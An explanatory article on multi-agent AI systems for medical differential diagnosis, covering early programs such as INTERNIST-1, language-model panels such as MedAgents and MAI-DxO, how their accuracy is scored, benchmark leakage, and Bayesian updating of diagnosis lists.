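# Multi-agent AI systems for differential diagnosis

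## How doctors reach a diagnosis and how AI agents divide the work

A differential diagnosis is the ranked list of diseases that could explain a patient's findings. Multi-agent AI systems build and revise this list by dividing the work among several roles, each played by a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to continue the text it is given). One role proposes diseases, another picks tests, another looks up evidence, and others reason as a cardiologist or a neurologist might. The first such systems appeared in 2023. Most of the debate about them is over whether dividing the work helps, since the same language model often diagnoses well when asked directly.

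### From complaint to diagnosis

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) works through the example of a 29-year-old woman in hospital with a sore throat and with swelling and bleeding around the tonsils. Antimicrobial drugs have not helped. A doctor would probably think first of an abscess beside the tonsil, which is common and fits most of these details. But an abscess usually responds to treatment and doesn't usually bleed, so the list of possible diagnoses grows to include a clotting disorder, a blood cancer, an unusual infection and a tumour.

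Each entry suggests something to ask or measure. The doctor can ask whether she bruises easily or has travelled, and order a blood count, which could move leukaemia sharply up the list or most of the way off it. If the blood tests are normal and nothing in her history suggests an exotic infection, the tumour moves from near the bottom of the list to near the top, and a scan and a biopsy become worth their cost and discomfort. In the published example, the questions also lead to a suspected malignancy, and then to the imaging, biopsy and specialist studies that establish the diagnosis.

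Doctors make two judgements each time they re-rank the possible diagnoses. *A Learning Health Care System Using Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (2017) describes these as how closely the patient's findings match a disease and how likely a doctor is to see that disease in a similar patient. A very rare disease that fits the findings closely can therefore rank below a common one that fits them loosely.

Doctors make some well-known errors in diagnosis. Anchoring is giving too much weight to the first hypothesis or finding. For example, a doctor who first suspects an abscess may read every later result as a complication of it. Premature closure is settling on a diagnosis before testing the alternatives, such as prescribing a second antibiotic without ordering a scan. For hard cases, hospitals partly address these errors with multidisciplinary case conferences, where specialists from several fields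 review one patient's record together. This lets someone who had no part in the first guess object to it. Multi-agent systems copy this meeting, and some give their agents the specialists' job titles.

### Agents, backbone models and panels

In this setting, an agent is a language model that is given a role, instructions and sometimes tools, such as a literature search, and produces output that other parts of the system use. *A Review of Multi-Agent AI Systems for Biological and Clinical Data Analysis* (Spieser, Balapour and colleagues, 2026) gives a more ambitious definition: an autonomous software entity that perceives its environment, makes decisions and acts toward goals. Many diagnostic agents are much simpler, consisting of a paragraph of instructions naming a medical specialty, plus the case.

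The backbone model is the language model that one or more of the agents run on. The panel is the set of agents whose opinions the system combines on one case. A specialist agent has instructions to reason as a particular kind of specialist, such as a neurologist. The orchestrator controls which agent acts next and what information that agent receives. It can be an ordinary program with fixed steps or an agent itself.

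A "panel of seven specialists" might be seven different models or one model called seven times with different instructions, and the two are easy to confuse in a diagram. MedAgents, the 2023 system described below, uses a single model for every role. So does Microsoft's MAI-DxO, whose roles are jobs such as choosing tests and challenging the leading diagnosis.

Agreement between agents is weaker evidence for a diagnosis when they are all the same model given different roles. Instructions can change which parts of its knowledge a model uses, but they can't add knowledge. A model told to answer as a haematologist, for example, will probably focus on the blood count. If training left the model with a false belief about a rare disease, every role inherits it, and seven votes for the same wrong answer look like a consensus. Models from different developers have at least some chance of failing on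 different cases, but how much has to be tested, since they are likely to share a lot of training text.

### The parts and what passes between them

Systems vary in which parts they include and what they call them. Most are some subset of these, in roughly this order:

| Part | What it receives | What it hands on |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | The doctor's notes, the patient's answers, the medical record | A summary: age, complaint, findings present, findings absent |
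| Hypothesis generator | The summary, then each new result | A ranked list of diseases, often with probabilities and the evidence for and against each |
| Test chooser | The ranked list, results so far, sometimes prices | A few questions or tests likely to separate the leading diseases |
| Retrieval | A disease name or a query | Passages from guidelines, papers or similar past cases |
| Specialist agents | The summary, the list, the retrieved passages | Written opinions, objections, missing diseases |
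| Aggregator | All the opinions | One report or one merged ranking |
| Final check | The merged ranking and the full record | Approval, or an objection that sends the case back |

The upper part of the table describes a loop. A test result goes back to the hypothesis generator, the ranking changes, and the test chooser works from the new ranking. The orchestrator ends the loop when confidence in the leading disease passes a threshold, when the budget runs out, or when no remaining test looks worth ordering.

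The parts of the system mostly exchange text, either as free prose or as a form with fixed fields that an ordinary program can check. An agent has only the text that the orchestrator supplies and whatever it can fetch with its tools, so many frameworks keep a shared record that every agent can read and write. In an example from Spieser and colleagues, an agent queries this record for a symptom instead of rereading the raw notes.

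The shared record is convenient, but it also lets errors spread. If the intake agent wrongly writes "no bleeding" for the woman with the sore throat, every later agent works from that false finding, even if its own reasoning is sound. Spieser and colleagues call these cascading errors, in which the effect of one agent's early false statement grows as other agents build on it.

### Programs before language models

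Very little of this layout is new. In *Reasoning foundations of medical diagnosis*, Ledley and Lusted (1959) used symbolic logic, probability and value theory to analyse how physicians reason. They treated the choice among diseases as a problem for Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when evidence arrives. Computers of the time ran jobs only in batches, as the later commentary *Reasoning Foundations of Medical Diagnosis Revisited* points out, so a program could not ask a question and wait for the answer.

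Within a decade it was in reach. Gorry (1967), in *Problem-Solving Strategies in a System for Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, described an interactive program at MIT with four components. An information structure held the medical knowledge. A pattern-sorting function decided which findings belonged to the same problem (a sore ankle probably has nothing to do with a cough). An inference function computed the probability of each disease M given the observed findings A₁ to Aₖ:

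P(M | A₁…Aₖ) = P(A₁…Aₖ | M) × P(M) / P(A₁…Aₖ)

Here P(M) is how common the disease is, and P(A₁…Aₖ | M) is how often patients with the disease show those findings. The formula multiplies these two quantities, which are the two judgements from the sore-throat case. The fourth component, the test-selection function, compared the price of each test with the expected value of its result. In Gorry's example, a doctor types in a persistent cough, the program requests a chest X-ray, and the cycle starts again with the result. The cycle ends when every remaining test costs more than its result is expected to be worth.

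*Sequential Diagnosis by Computer* (Gorry and Barnett, 1968) presented the approach to doctors in JAMA. The program's calculations included penalties for wrong diagnoses. Borst (1999), in a commentary with the same title, cites a penalty of 1,000,000 for calling a malignant tumour benign and 100,000 for the reverse. People had to supply all of these numbers and every probability. They also had to specify which findings tended to occur together, or the program would count the same evidence twice. Borst also re-examined the published results, which covered 35 diseases and 57 signs and symptoms. The program gave the correct diagnosis an average probability of 0.69 for diseases with more than ten cases in the study, and 0.26 for the rest. According to Borst, the difference could be random, or the stored probabilities may have been better for common diseases.

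INTERNIST-1, built at the University of Pittsburgh from the early 1970s, was designed to diagnose diseases across internal medicine. *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) describes how it scored them. Each finding in a disease's profile had an evoking strength from 0 to 5 (how strongly it suggests the disease) and a frequency from 1 to 5 (how often patients with the disease have it), which the program converted into points. For alcoholic hepatitis, a history of chronic alcoholism adds 10 points, jaundice adds 4, and a biopsy finding called Mallory bodies adds 20. Most patients with the disease have a fever, so not having one subtracts 15. The total is 19, before any deduction for findings that alcoholic hepatitis can't explain.

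The program accepted the leading disease only when its score was at least 90 points higher than the next disease's. Otherwise, it chose questions based on how many diseases had scores near the top. If there were two to four, it asked about findings that would widen the gaps between their scores. If there were five or more, it asked about findings that those diseases usually cause, since each "no" might eliminate one.

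The Pittsburgh team tested INTERNIST-1 on 19 cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published in 1969, containing 43 major diagnoses. The program got 25 right, which is respectable for a system based on hand-assigned points. The hospital's clinicians got 28, and the experts who had discussed the cases in the journal got 35. But the team had gone through 42 cases to find those 19, because each of the others had at least one major diagnosis that was missing from the knowledge base, even after 15 person-years of work on more than 500 diseases. The program also had premature closure built in, because it couldn't withdraw a conclusion when contradictory evidence turned up later.

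Building and maintaining the knowledge base was a persistent bottleneck. Miller (2010), in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis*, reports that a single disease profile typically took two to four weeks of full-time work, and that construction and upkeep eventually took about 50 person-years. When Pople designed a richer successor that could represent the timing and severity of an illness, Myers, the senior clinician, said he had already put in a person-decade and did not have another person-century left in him. Time was also a constraint for users, since a consultation took 60 to 90 minutes, including translating the case into the program's vocabulary of findings.

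### MedAgents and the first language-model panels

Language models removed that bottleneck more or less as a side effect. A model trained on general text has usable but uneven knowledge of many diseases, and it can take a case written in ordinary prose. A single prompt lacks the explicit division of work that Gorry's program had, and the panels of 2023 and 2024 restored some of it.

Tang, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *MedAgents*, built what they believed to be the first multi-agent framework in medicine. It answers multiple-choice questions in five stages:

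1. The model reads the question and names the relevant specialties, typically five for the question and two for the answer options.
2. In the role of each specialist in turn, it writes an analysis. The option specialists also receive the question specialists' analyses.
3. In the role of a medical report assistant, it condenses all of this into one report.
4. Each specialist agent answers yes or no to the report. A "no" comes with a proposed change, the model revises the report, and the vote repeats until all agree or five rounds have passed.
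5. In the role of decision maker, the model picks an option on the basis of the final report.

The question already contains the findings, so no agent here chooses tests. The agents also don't retrieve medical evidence, so any they use comes from the model's training.

Averaged over nine sets of exam-style questions, GPT-4 scored 80.6% when asked directly and 86.7% when run as the MedAgents panel. Self-consistency, which samples the same model several times (five here) and takes the majority answer, is a more informative baseline. It scored 83.0%, or 85.4% when the prompt included a few worked examples. With the weaker GPT-3.5, the panel beat self-consistency without worked examples by 1.2 points. The comparison did not hold the single model and the panel to the same number of model calls or tokens, and on most of the question sets MedAgents makes ten calls before voting starts. Both models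 are several generations old, so these scores are weak evidence of how current systems perform.

The ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a system to see what each contributed, has probably held up better. On MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions, Tang and colleagues got 55% by asking the model to think step by step. Adding the separate specialist analyses raised accuracy to 62%, the summary report raised it to 65%, and the rounds of voting and revision raised it to 67%. The last stage, which most resembles a case conference, therefore added two points, and most of the gain came from having the model look at the question several times from different angles. Having more specialists didn't always help, since removing the least relevant one raised MedQA accuracy from 63.8% to 66.2%. MDAgents, a 2024 system, fits the size of the panel to the difficulty of the case.

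### Why divide the work at all

Of these reasons, breadth has the most direct support in that ablation. The correct disease can't be ranked first unless it is on the list, and several passes over a case, each with different instructions, have more chances to include it.

Mutual criticism among agents is meant to counter anchoring. An agent told only to challenge the leading diagnosis has no earlier guess of its own to defend. It is less clear how well this works when the agents defending and challenging the diagnosis run on the same underlying model, because neither can produce an objection that the model never learned.

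Dividing the work also leaves a record that a reviewer can read to see which agent proposed a disease, which result moved it up the list, and where the reasoning went wrong. The INTERNIST-1 team did this kind of review in 1982 and traced six of their program's errors to a single fault, crediting findings to the wrong disease. A language-model panel's record is easier to read but less trustworthy, because an agent's written explanation may not reflect how the model reached its answer, whereas INTERNIST-1 used the scores in its record to reach its diagnoses.

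The main doubt about multi-agent systems is that one strong model may do as well. A capable model can list alternatives, argue against its preferred diagnosis and revise it, all in one long answer. In tests by Nori and colleagues on a set of difficult published cases, OpenAI's o3 model got 78.6% right by itself and between 79.9% and 85.5% inside MAI-DxO, depending on the settings. Panels also use 15 to 50 times as many tokens as a standalone model, according to Spieser and colleagues. Their review reports some very large gains for multi-agent systems, including a rise from 30.3% to 87.2% in the accuracy of oncology decisions. But they gave priority to studies in which the multi-agent system had beaten a single agent, so their review can't show how often multi-agent systems fail to do so.

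## Setting the task and the measure of success

A builder first has to decide what information the system starts with and what it must produce. These decisions affect any comparison between a panel and a single model, because a score of 80% can mean very different things under different rules.

### What goes in and what comes out

The simplest input is a vignette, a written case summary that gives the findings all at once. Someone has already examined the patient, chosen the tests and left out most of what turned out not to matter. A full hospital record is longer and messier, with repeated blood counts, abbreviations and notes copied from earlier visits. In sequential diagnosis, the system starts with little information, perhaps only a complaint, and has to ask questions and order tests. A score on vignettes therefore measures how well a system interprets findings, while a score in sequential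 diagnosis also depends on what it asked and when it stopped.

A model can be much less accurate when it has to request information about a patient than when it receives everything at once. In *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024) tested Meta's Llama 2 Chat both ways on the same hospital cases. It got 58.8% right when it received the whole work-up, and 45.5% when it had to request each examination and test.

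A system can output a single diagnosis, a ranked list of possible diagnoses, a recommended test or a referral. A single diagnosis is the easiest to score, but a ranked list is better when the diagnosis is still uncertain because it includes other conditions for the doctor to rule out. Recommended tests are harder to score because several choices can be reasonable. Researchers usually compare them with guidelines or with the tests the patient's own doctors ordered.

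Scores for test selection and diagnostic accuracy can move in opposite directions. In *MIMIC-Note-Extract*, Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite request findings from hospital records, first with minimal reasoning and then with high reasoning. Diagnostic accuracy rose from 81.9% to 84.2%, but the share of pancreatitis patients for whom the model obtained every relevant kind of laboratory result fell from 78.7% to 47.1%. Accuracy alone wouldn't reveal this drop, which could reflect either fewer unnecessary requests or a skipped safety check.

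Choosing the right specialist requires less precision than making the right diagnosis. *Evaluating large language model workflows in clinical decision support* covers 2,000 emergency-department cases and scores models on diagnosis, choice of specialist and urgency. A system that mistakes one heart-rhythm disorder for another gets the diagnosis wrong but still sends the patient to a cardiologist.

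### Scoring the first answer and the whole list

Top-k accuracy is the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis is among the first k on the list. It never falls as k grows, so a top-k figure means little without its k. In *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models*, McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2023) tested a Google model on 302 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The same lists had a top-10 accuracy of 59% and a top-1 accuracy of 29%.

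The number of entries matters too. In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, Google's AMIE system competed with primary care doctors, who listed 5.36 diagnoses on average when ten was the maximum. At k = 10, AMIE had nearly twice as many chances. (It also led at k = 1, where list length gives no advantage.)

Neither measure shows whether the rest of the list is any good. For that, somebody has to write down which diseases deserve consideration, and then count how many the system found. Here are three invented cases:

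| Correct diagnosis | Diseases worth considering | System's list, in order | Top-1 | Top-3 | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulmonary embolism | Pulmonary embolism, heart attack, pneumonia, collapsed lung | Pulmonary embolism, panic attack, muscle strain | Yes | Yes | 1 of 4 |
| Appendicitis | Appendicitis, ectopic pregnancy, ovarian torsion, kidney stone | Ovarian torsion, ectopic pregnancy, appendicitis | No | Yes | 3 of 4 |
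| Influenza | Influenza, COVID-19, pneumonia, strep throat | COVID-19, pneumonia, strep throat | No | No | 3 of 4 |
| All three | | | 33% | 67% | 58% |

The pulmonary embolism case gets full marks on top-1 and top-3, although its list leaves out a heart attack. Every disease on the influenza case's list is worth considering, but the case scores zero on both measures. A system could score well on completeness (recall, in statistical terms) by listing fifty diseases, so scorers pair it with precision, the share of the system's list that belongs there. Precision is one in three for the embolism case and three in three for the others.

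Lim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *H-DDx*, extended both measures to give credit for near misses. They used ICD-10, the international classification that assigns each disease a code within a four-level tree. Before comparing the two lists, their method adds every broader category above each disease. One form of influenza, J11.1, brings in J11 (influenza), J09–J18 (influenza and pneumonia) and J00–J99 (respiratory diseases). If C is the expanded reference list and Ĉ the expanded list from the system, then for one patient:

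precision = |C ∩ Ĉ| / |Ĉ|
recall = |C ∩ Ĉ| / |C|

The final score averages precision and recall separately across patients, then takes their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Suppose each list has one entry and the correct answer is influenza. An answer of unspecified pneumonia (J18.9) shares two of its four codes with influenza and scores 0.5, while migraine shares none and scores 0.

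This reordered the 22 models that Lim and colleagues tested. MediPhi, a small model adapted for medicine, went from 20th on top-5 accuracy to 2nd. However, all 22 scores fell between 0.29 and 0.37, so small differences could move a model many places. Closeness in the classification is also only a rough guide to which diagnoses a doctor has to consider together. For example, heart attack and acid reflux are in different chapters, but both can cause chest pain.

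Specialists can also rate a list directly. McDuff and colleagues asked specialists to write their own list of at least five diagnoses for each case, then grade the model's list against it. The specialists gave 55% of the model's lists the top mark for comprehensiveness, meaning no reasonable candidate was missing.

### When two names mean the same disease

All of these measures require deciding whether the system's wording matches the reference. Exact matching is inadequate because models can write the same disease in many ways. In Lim and colleagues' test, the models produced 4,905 different strings for 730 patients.

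Exact matching also counts an answer as wrong when it is only less detailed than the reference. *MTDiag* (2026) gives the example of a model that answers with the code for a heart attack when the reference is a heart attack involving one particular artery. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* applied an exact-match rule to both models and physicians, and acknowledges that the rule may understate how useful a nearly correct answer is.

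The rule for counting a diagnosis as correct can be too loose. In *Evaluating the Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models*, GPT-4's accuracy on 104 cases rose from 31.7% to 71.2% when any disease in the right ICD-10 chapter (roughly, the right body system) counted as correct. Some near misses are also real errors. One model tested by Hager and colleagues kept answering "gallstones" for patients with cholecystitis, an inflamed gallbladder. Many people have gallstones that need no treatment, so a doctor would want that answer marked wrong.

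Most recent studies use a judge model, a language model that scores whether a proposed diagnosis matches the reference diagnosis. McDuff and colleagues gave their judge model each pair of diagnosis names with the question "Is our predicted diagnosis correct (y/n)?" and got results broadly similar to the specialists'. A judge model can also score every case, whereas lookup tables omit some diagnoses. *MedGuideX* (2026) rejected one official table because it covered only about 30% of the diagnoses.

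Judges can do very well on this narrow yes-or-no question. In *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment* (2025), the judge agreed with the consensus of three physicians in every case checked, while individual physicians agreed with it 92.67% of the time.

Judges are less reliable when they have to award marks on a scale. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) gave three leading models the same answers and scoring guides that physicians had used. On *New England Journal* cases, the average mark was 71% from Claude Opus 4.6, 80% from GPT-5 and 88% from the physicians. Changing the judge from Claude to GPT-5 raised the score by nine points, more than MAI-DxO's largest gain over o3 working alone. A panel from one paper can't be fairly compared with a single model from another if the judges differ. Using the same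 judge for both helps, but its scores could still be biased toward one system's writing style.

Buckley and colleagues improved agreement with physicians by training a smaller model on a few physician-scored cases for each task. On the journal cases, agreement rose from 82% to 92%, the same rate at which physicians agreed with each other. *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends checking a judge against physicians separately for each criterion, since a judge that recognises a correct diagnosis may still be poor at grading safety.

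Physician graders are slow and expensive, and they disagree with each other. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) compared the scores of a jury of judge models and a second human panel with those of the original expert panels. For the quality of the differential, the jury's correlation with the experts was 0.52 and the second human panel's was 0.11. The second panel rescored only 30 cases, so its correlation is uncertain, but it is low enough to cast doubt on any study that relies on one small group of graders.

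### Where the test cases come from

MedQA, the set of licensing-exam questions that MedAgents used for its ablation, is easy to score because each question lists exactly one correct option. But a model can find that option by eliminating the others, so a correct answer is only weak evidence that it would have named the disease without a list to choose from.

DDXPlus has about 1.3 million synthetic patients, each with one of 49 diseases and, on average, ten symptoms and three items of medical history. It also includes a reference differential for each patient, which real records rarely contain. But a program generated the patients, so a high score partly reflects agreement with that program's assumptions about disease, and the dataset covers far fewer diseases than clinicians see in practice.

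RareBench collects cases of rare disease, many described by lists of standardised symptom terms. These cases test knowledge that common ones don't, but they also remove the need to weigh how common a disease is, the P(M) in Gorry's formula. A system that always ranked rare diseases first could do well on RareBench but order many unnecessary genetic tests in an ordinary clinic.

Published teaching cases have a similar bias, because journals choose them for being unusual. They are plentiful, and MedCaseReasoning alone, one of the sets used in *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026), has 14,489 cases from published reports. Case writers already know the diagnosis, and their opening lines can reveal a lot about it. Buckley and colleagues showed GPT-5 only the first 50 tokens (about 40 words) or fewer of *New England Journal* cases that typically run to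 1,600 tokens. The correct diagnosis was in its top ten for 42% of the cases but came first in only 12%. Much of a respectable top-10 score may therefore come from informed guessing. The Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark, on which Microsoft tested MAI-DxO, uses cases from the same journal but releases most findings only on request.

MIMIC-IV is closer to ordinary practice. It holds de-identified records of almost 300,000 patients from one Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019. A simulation built on it can only return results for tests the patient had, so a sensible request may return no result. An available result also hints that a doctor suspected something. Schwethelm and colleagues point out that discharge summaries, which supply much of the case text, are retrospective and may omit distracting observations and rival hypotheses. The final diagnosis may rest on information nobody had when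 the patient arrived.

AgentClinic simulates the consultation. One language model plays the patient, another supplies test results, and the system under test has to question them. AgentClinic draws its cases from MedQA and the *New England Journal*, so it inherits some of their problems. Simulated patients are also unusually good at giving a history, whereas real people in an emergency department forget things, ramble and contradict themselves. Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues (2026), in *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, found that 99.3% of their simulated patient's answers agreed with the patient's record.

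### Cases the model may have seen before

Leakage occurs when test cases, or discussions of them, are in a model's training data, so that the model can reproduce an answer it couldn't have worked out. Exam questions and published cases are the most likely to leak. MIMIC-IV requires registration, which makes leakage less likely, but Ferber and colleagues still suggest reading their results as a possible upper bound.

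The cleanest remedy for training-data contamination is to use cases newer than the model. Buckley and colleagues tested models on 50 *New England Journal* cases from 2025 or later, after the models' training cutoff. They also used cases that had never been released online. Each new backbone model may need another set, though, because its training data could include the earlier cases.

Multi-agent systems add a second route for leakage. An agent with web search can find the published case during the test, even if the case was not in the backbone's training data, so the search has to exclude the source. Leakage also makes it harder to measure what a panel adds. If the backbone has memorized most of the answers, the panel and the single model will both score near the top, leaving little room for a difference.

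### Models that have to ask for information

Hager and colleagues' study was an early large test of models gathering information from real records, and it is now mainly of historical interest. It used records from 2,400 MIMIC-IV patients with appendicitis, cholecystitis, diverticulitis or pancreatitis. The data rules at the time barred OpenAI's and Google's services, so the team tested Llama 2 and models derived from it. Accuracy fell by 11 to 13 points in all three models that had to request information. On 80 cases with all the information supplied, doctors were 16 to 25 points more accurate than the models.

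Some of the errors were very basic. The models tried to use nonexistent tools once every two to five patients. Llama 2 Chat correctly labelled only 26.5% of abnormally low laboratory results, even with the normal range printed beside them. Presenting the same findings in a different order changed the model's accuracy on pancreatitis by up to 18 points.

Newer models have surpassed most of these results. Schwethelm and colleagues, a team that includes Hager, built a test with 10,000 cases and 19 diseases in which the model requests particular examinations, laboratory tests and scans. The larger models scored 82% to 88%, but a very small one scored only 51.3%. The test is easier in one important respect, because the model receives the names of the 19 candidate diseases and only has to choose among them.

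Ferber and colleagues' agent, MIRA, questions a simulated patient and orders tests through a mock hospital record system. On 311 MIMIC-IV cases covering eight diseases, it got 87.8% right, against 78.1% for four board-certified physicians using the same simulation. The physicians requested 28.3% of the blood tests in the original records and MIRA requested 51.1%, so some of the accuracy gap may come from how doctors behave when they use an unfamiliar interface and can't see the patient. MIRA is a single agent with 11 tools, so it reached this accuracy without a panel of agents.

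### Good final diagnoses and incomplete lists

*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4, on 29 teaching vignettes from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Each case unfolds in steps, with select-all-that-apply questions about the differential, the tests, the final diagnosis and the treatment. Each model answered every vignette three times, and medical students marked the 16,254 responses against the manual's answers.

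The models did best on the final diagnosis and worst on the differential. The study's failure rate is the share of questions that a model did not get fully correct. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports that this rate exceeded 0.80 for the differential in every model and stayed below 0.40 for the final diagnosis. Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle on a single answer too early, an error called premature closure.

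The scoring rule probably accounts for some of that gap. One missing or extra disease makes the whole answer wrong, and such an error becomes more likely as the number of options grows. A model that judges each option correctly 90% of the time, independently, would get a five-option question completely right 59% of the time and a fifteen-option question only 21% of the time. But the study also has an accuracy measure that appears to allow partial credit, and on that measure the score for the differential was still about 21 points below the score for the final diagnosis, so the weakness looks real, though smaller than the failure rates suggest.

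Rao and colleagues tested the models without web search, retrieval, calculators or other agents, and left the reasoning setting off wherever a model had one. The results are therefore a baseline for models answering directly, and are weak evidence of the best that current systems can do. No doctors took the test, so it can't show whether a failure rate of 0.80 is unusually bad. The vignettes are also public, so some models may have been trained on them. The differential is still the step where extra agents have the most room to improve on a single model.

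## Generating and revising the list of possible diagnoses

The models that Rao and colleagues tested did worst on the differential, and models also do poorly on it outside teaching vignettes. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) tested 32 models on cancer cases, and their scores for the differential averaged 23 points below their diagnostic accuracy. Some of that gap may come from automated scoring, which is less reliable for differentials. In a multi-agent system, the hypothesis generator produces the differential.

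### What the generator receives and stores

The generator first ranks diseases using the case summary. On later calls, it also receives its previous list and any new results. A complete entry contains the name of the disease, the findings for and against it, and a probability. For a patient with chest pain, the entry for pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) might list sudden breathlessness as evidence for it, the absence of leg swelling as evidence against it, and a probability of 0.30.

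The generator in *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* returns three diseases and a one-sentence justification for each, with no separate field for evidence against each disease.

Some part of the system has to store the list of possible diagnoses between calls. In *MEDDxAgent* (Rose, Hung and colleagues, 2025), the orchestrator stores the current ranking, along with the patient's profile and a log of every step. In MAI-DxO, a role called Dr. Hypothesis maintains the list.

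The generator can score a fixed list of diseases instead of writing out its own. *Think Like a Doctor* (2026) adds a layer to a small language model to give each of 338 diseases a probability, and passes the top few to a second model for checking. Scoring worked better than having the model write out disease names, but such a generator can't propose a disease outside its fixed list.

### When the right disease is missing

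Rose and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full profiles of 100 patients with rare diseases, along with passages from PubMed, a database of medical papers. The correct disease was first on its list in 45% of cases, in the top three in 60% and in the top five in 72%. If later agents can choose only from the top three, they can't get more than 60% of these cases right.

Some systems restrict later agents to the diagnoses on the initial list. In the counterfactual framework, the specialist agents and the final judge are instructed to pick only one of the three diseases the generator proposed.

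Later agents may also fail to notice that the correct diagnosis is missing from the list. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) removed the correct option from 500 MedQA questions. Five leading models still picked one of the remaining options 55% to 81% of the time. Safety-oriented instructions made this less common but did not eliminate it.

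Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, include an entry for "something else" in their list, which is a simple safeguard against missing a diagnosis. A system can also check directly whether anything is missing. *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026) does this once, before the first follow-up question, and allows up to three extra search terms. The system has the least information about the patient at that point, so repeating the check after a surprising result would probably catch more.

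A longer list can prompt more tests and gives the doctor more to read. Keeping about ten diseases internally and showing the doctor three to five seems a sensible compromise, as long as dangerous diseases stay on the list until a result rules them out.

### Updating the list with Bayes' rule

In an invented example, a patient has chest pain and breathlessness, and only three diseases are possible. The generator initially assigns probabilities of 0.50 to pneumonia, 0.30 to pulmonary embolism and 0.20 to pericarditis (inflammation of the sac around the heart). The patient is then found to have no fever. Bayes' rule multiplies each probability by the chance that someone with that disease would have no fever, then divides each product by their sum so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

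| Disease | Before | Chance of no fever | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Pulmonary embolism | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| Pericarditis | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.44 | 1.00 (before rounding) |

All three diseases can occur without a fever, but pneumonia usually causes one, so its probability falls by more than half and pulmonary embolism moves from second place to first.

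In the same calculation, a disease left off the list has a probability of zero, which stays zero whatever it is multiplied by. If this patient is having a heart attack and the list omits it, no result can add it, and the probabilities of the three listed diseases will still add up to 1.

Counting the same finding twice also distorts the list. Suppose the history includes "no fever" and the nurse's notes include a normal temperature. A program that treats these as separate findings raises the probability of pulmonary embolism to 0.73, even though it has no new evidence.

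Doctors also rarely know the figures in the third column exactly. *Knowing Less After a Diagnostic Test* (2026) shows that when a test's accuracy is uncertain, the result can leave a doctor with a wider range of possible probabilities than before. If the chance that a patient with pulmonary embolism has no fever is between 0.2 and 0.9, the new probability of embolism could be anywhere from 0.23 to 0.57. That range includes the original 0.30, so the doctor can't tell whether the finding made an embolism more or less likely.

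### Do the models' probabilities follow the evidence?

A language model can state a probability for each diagnosis in its answer, or a program can calculate one from how likely the model is to generate the disease's name. Either way, the probabilities should be calibrated, which means about 70% of the diagnoses given a probability of 0.70 are correct.

Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, calculated probabilities for nine models from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi families. They divided 1,050 published cases into about 26 findings each and revealed the findings one at a time. After each one, the model could wait or choose among ten diseases. The study measured expected calibration error, which sorts N predictions into groups by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence:

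ECE = Σ (|Bₘ| / N) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here Bₘ is one group, acc is the share of its predictions that were correct, and conf is their average confidence. A model that is always 90% confident and right half the time has an error of 40 points. Feng and colleagues tested seven of the models with extended reasoning off and on. The error was higher in every model with extended reasoning on, ranging from 40 to 90 points, compared with 31 to 78 with it off.

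With reasoning on, the models also answered before the evidence was sufficient in at least 94% of cases. A well-calibrated model would be less confident when it had less evidence, so answering early doesn't excuse the calibration error. Most of the seven models were small or mid-sized, and the strongest current models could do considerably better.

Under Bayes' rule, the order of the findings does not affect the result. But when Feng and colleagues reordered the early findings, 29% to 53% of the final outcomes changed. The probabilities were nearly the same in both orders, at least in the cases where the model had not yet answered when the evidence became sufficient. Much of the instability therefore seems to come from the timing of the model's answer, which a system could set with a separate rule.

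Bao and colleagues report more encouraging results with Decision2Care, which has a model assign a probability to every option at each step instead of writing an answer. On 546 emergency admissions covering 12 diseases, the average probability assigned to the true disease rose from 0.68 with the history alone to 0.91 at the end. New evidence replaced a wrong leading diagnosis with the right one in 22.7% of cases and displaced a right one in only 0.7%.

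One of these patients had recently had their gallbladder removed, yet the system initially estimated gallbladder inflammation at 0.89 and pulmonary embolism at 0.05. The estimate for embolism rose to 0.45 after an abdominal CT scan and 0.96 after a chest CT, so later results corrected a bad initial mistake. Decision2Care has no panel, which shows that a system can revise its list well without one, although choosing among 12 diseases is easier than open diagnosis.

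Some systems do the Bayesian arithmetic outside the language model. *MedClarify* (2026) adds an explicit Bayes step because a model given an updated case may not adjust its confidence to match the evidence. In *MoBayes* (2026), the language model only interprets the patient's answers and phrases the questions, while a separate program holds the probabilities. This makes the arithmetic reliable, but someone has to build and maintain a table of how often each disease causes each finding, work that was the bottleneck for INTERNIST-1.

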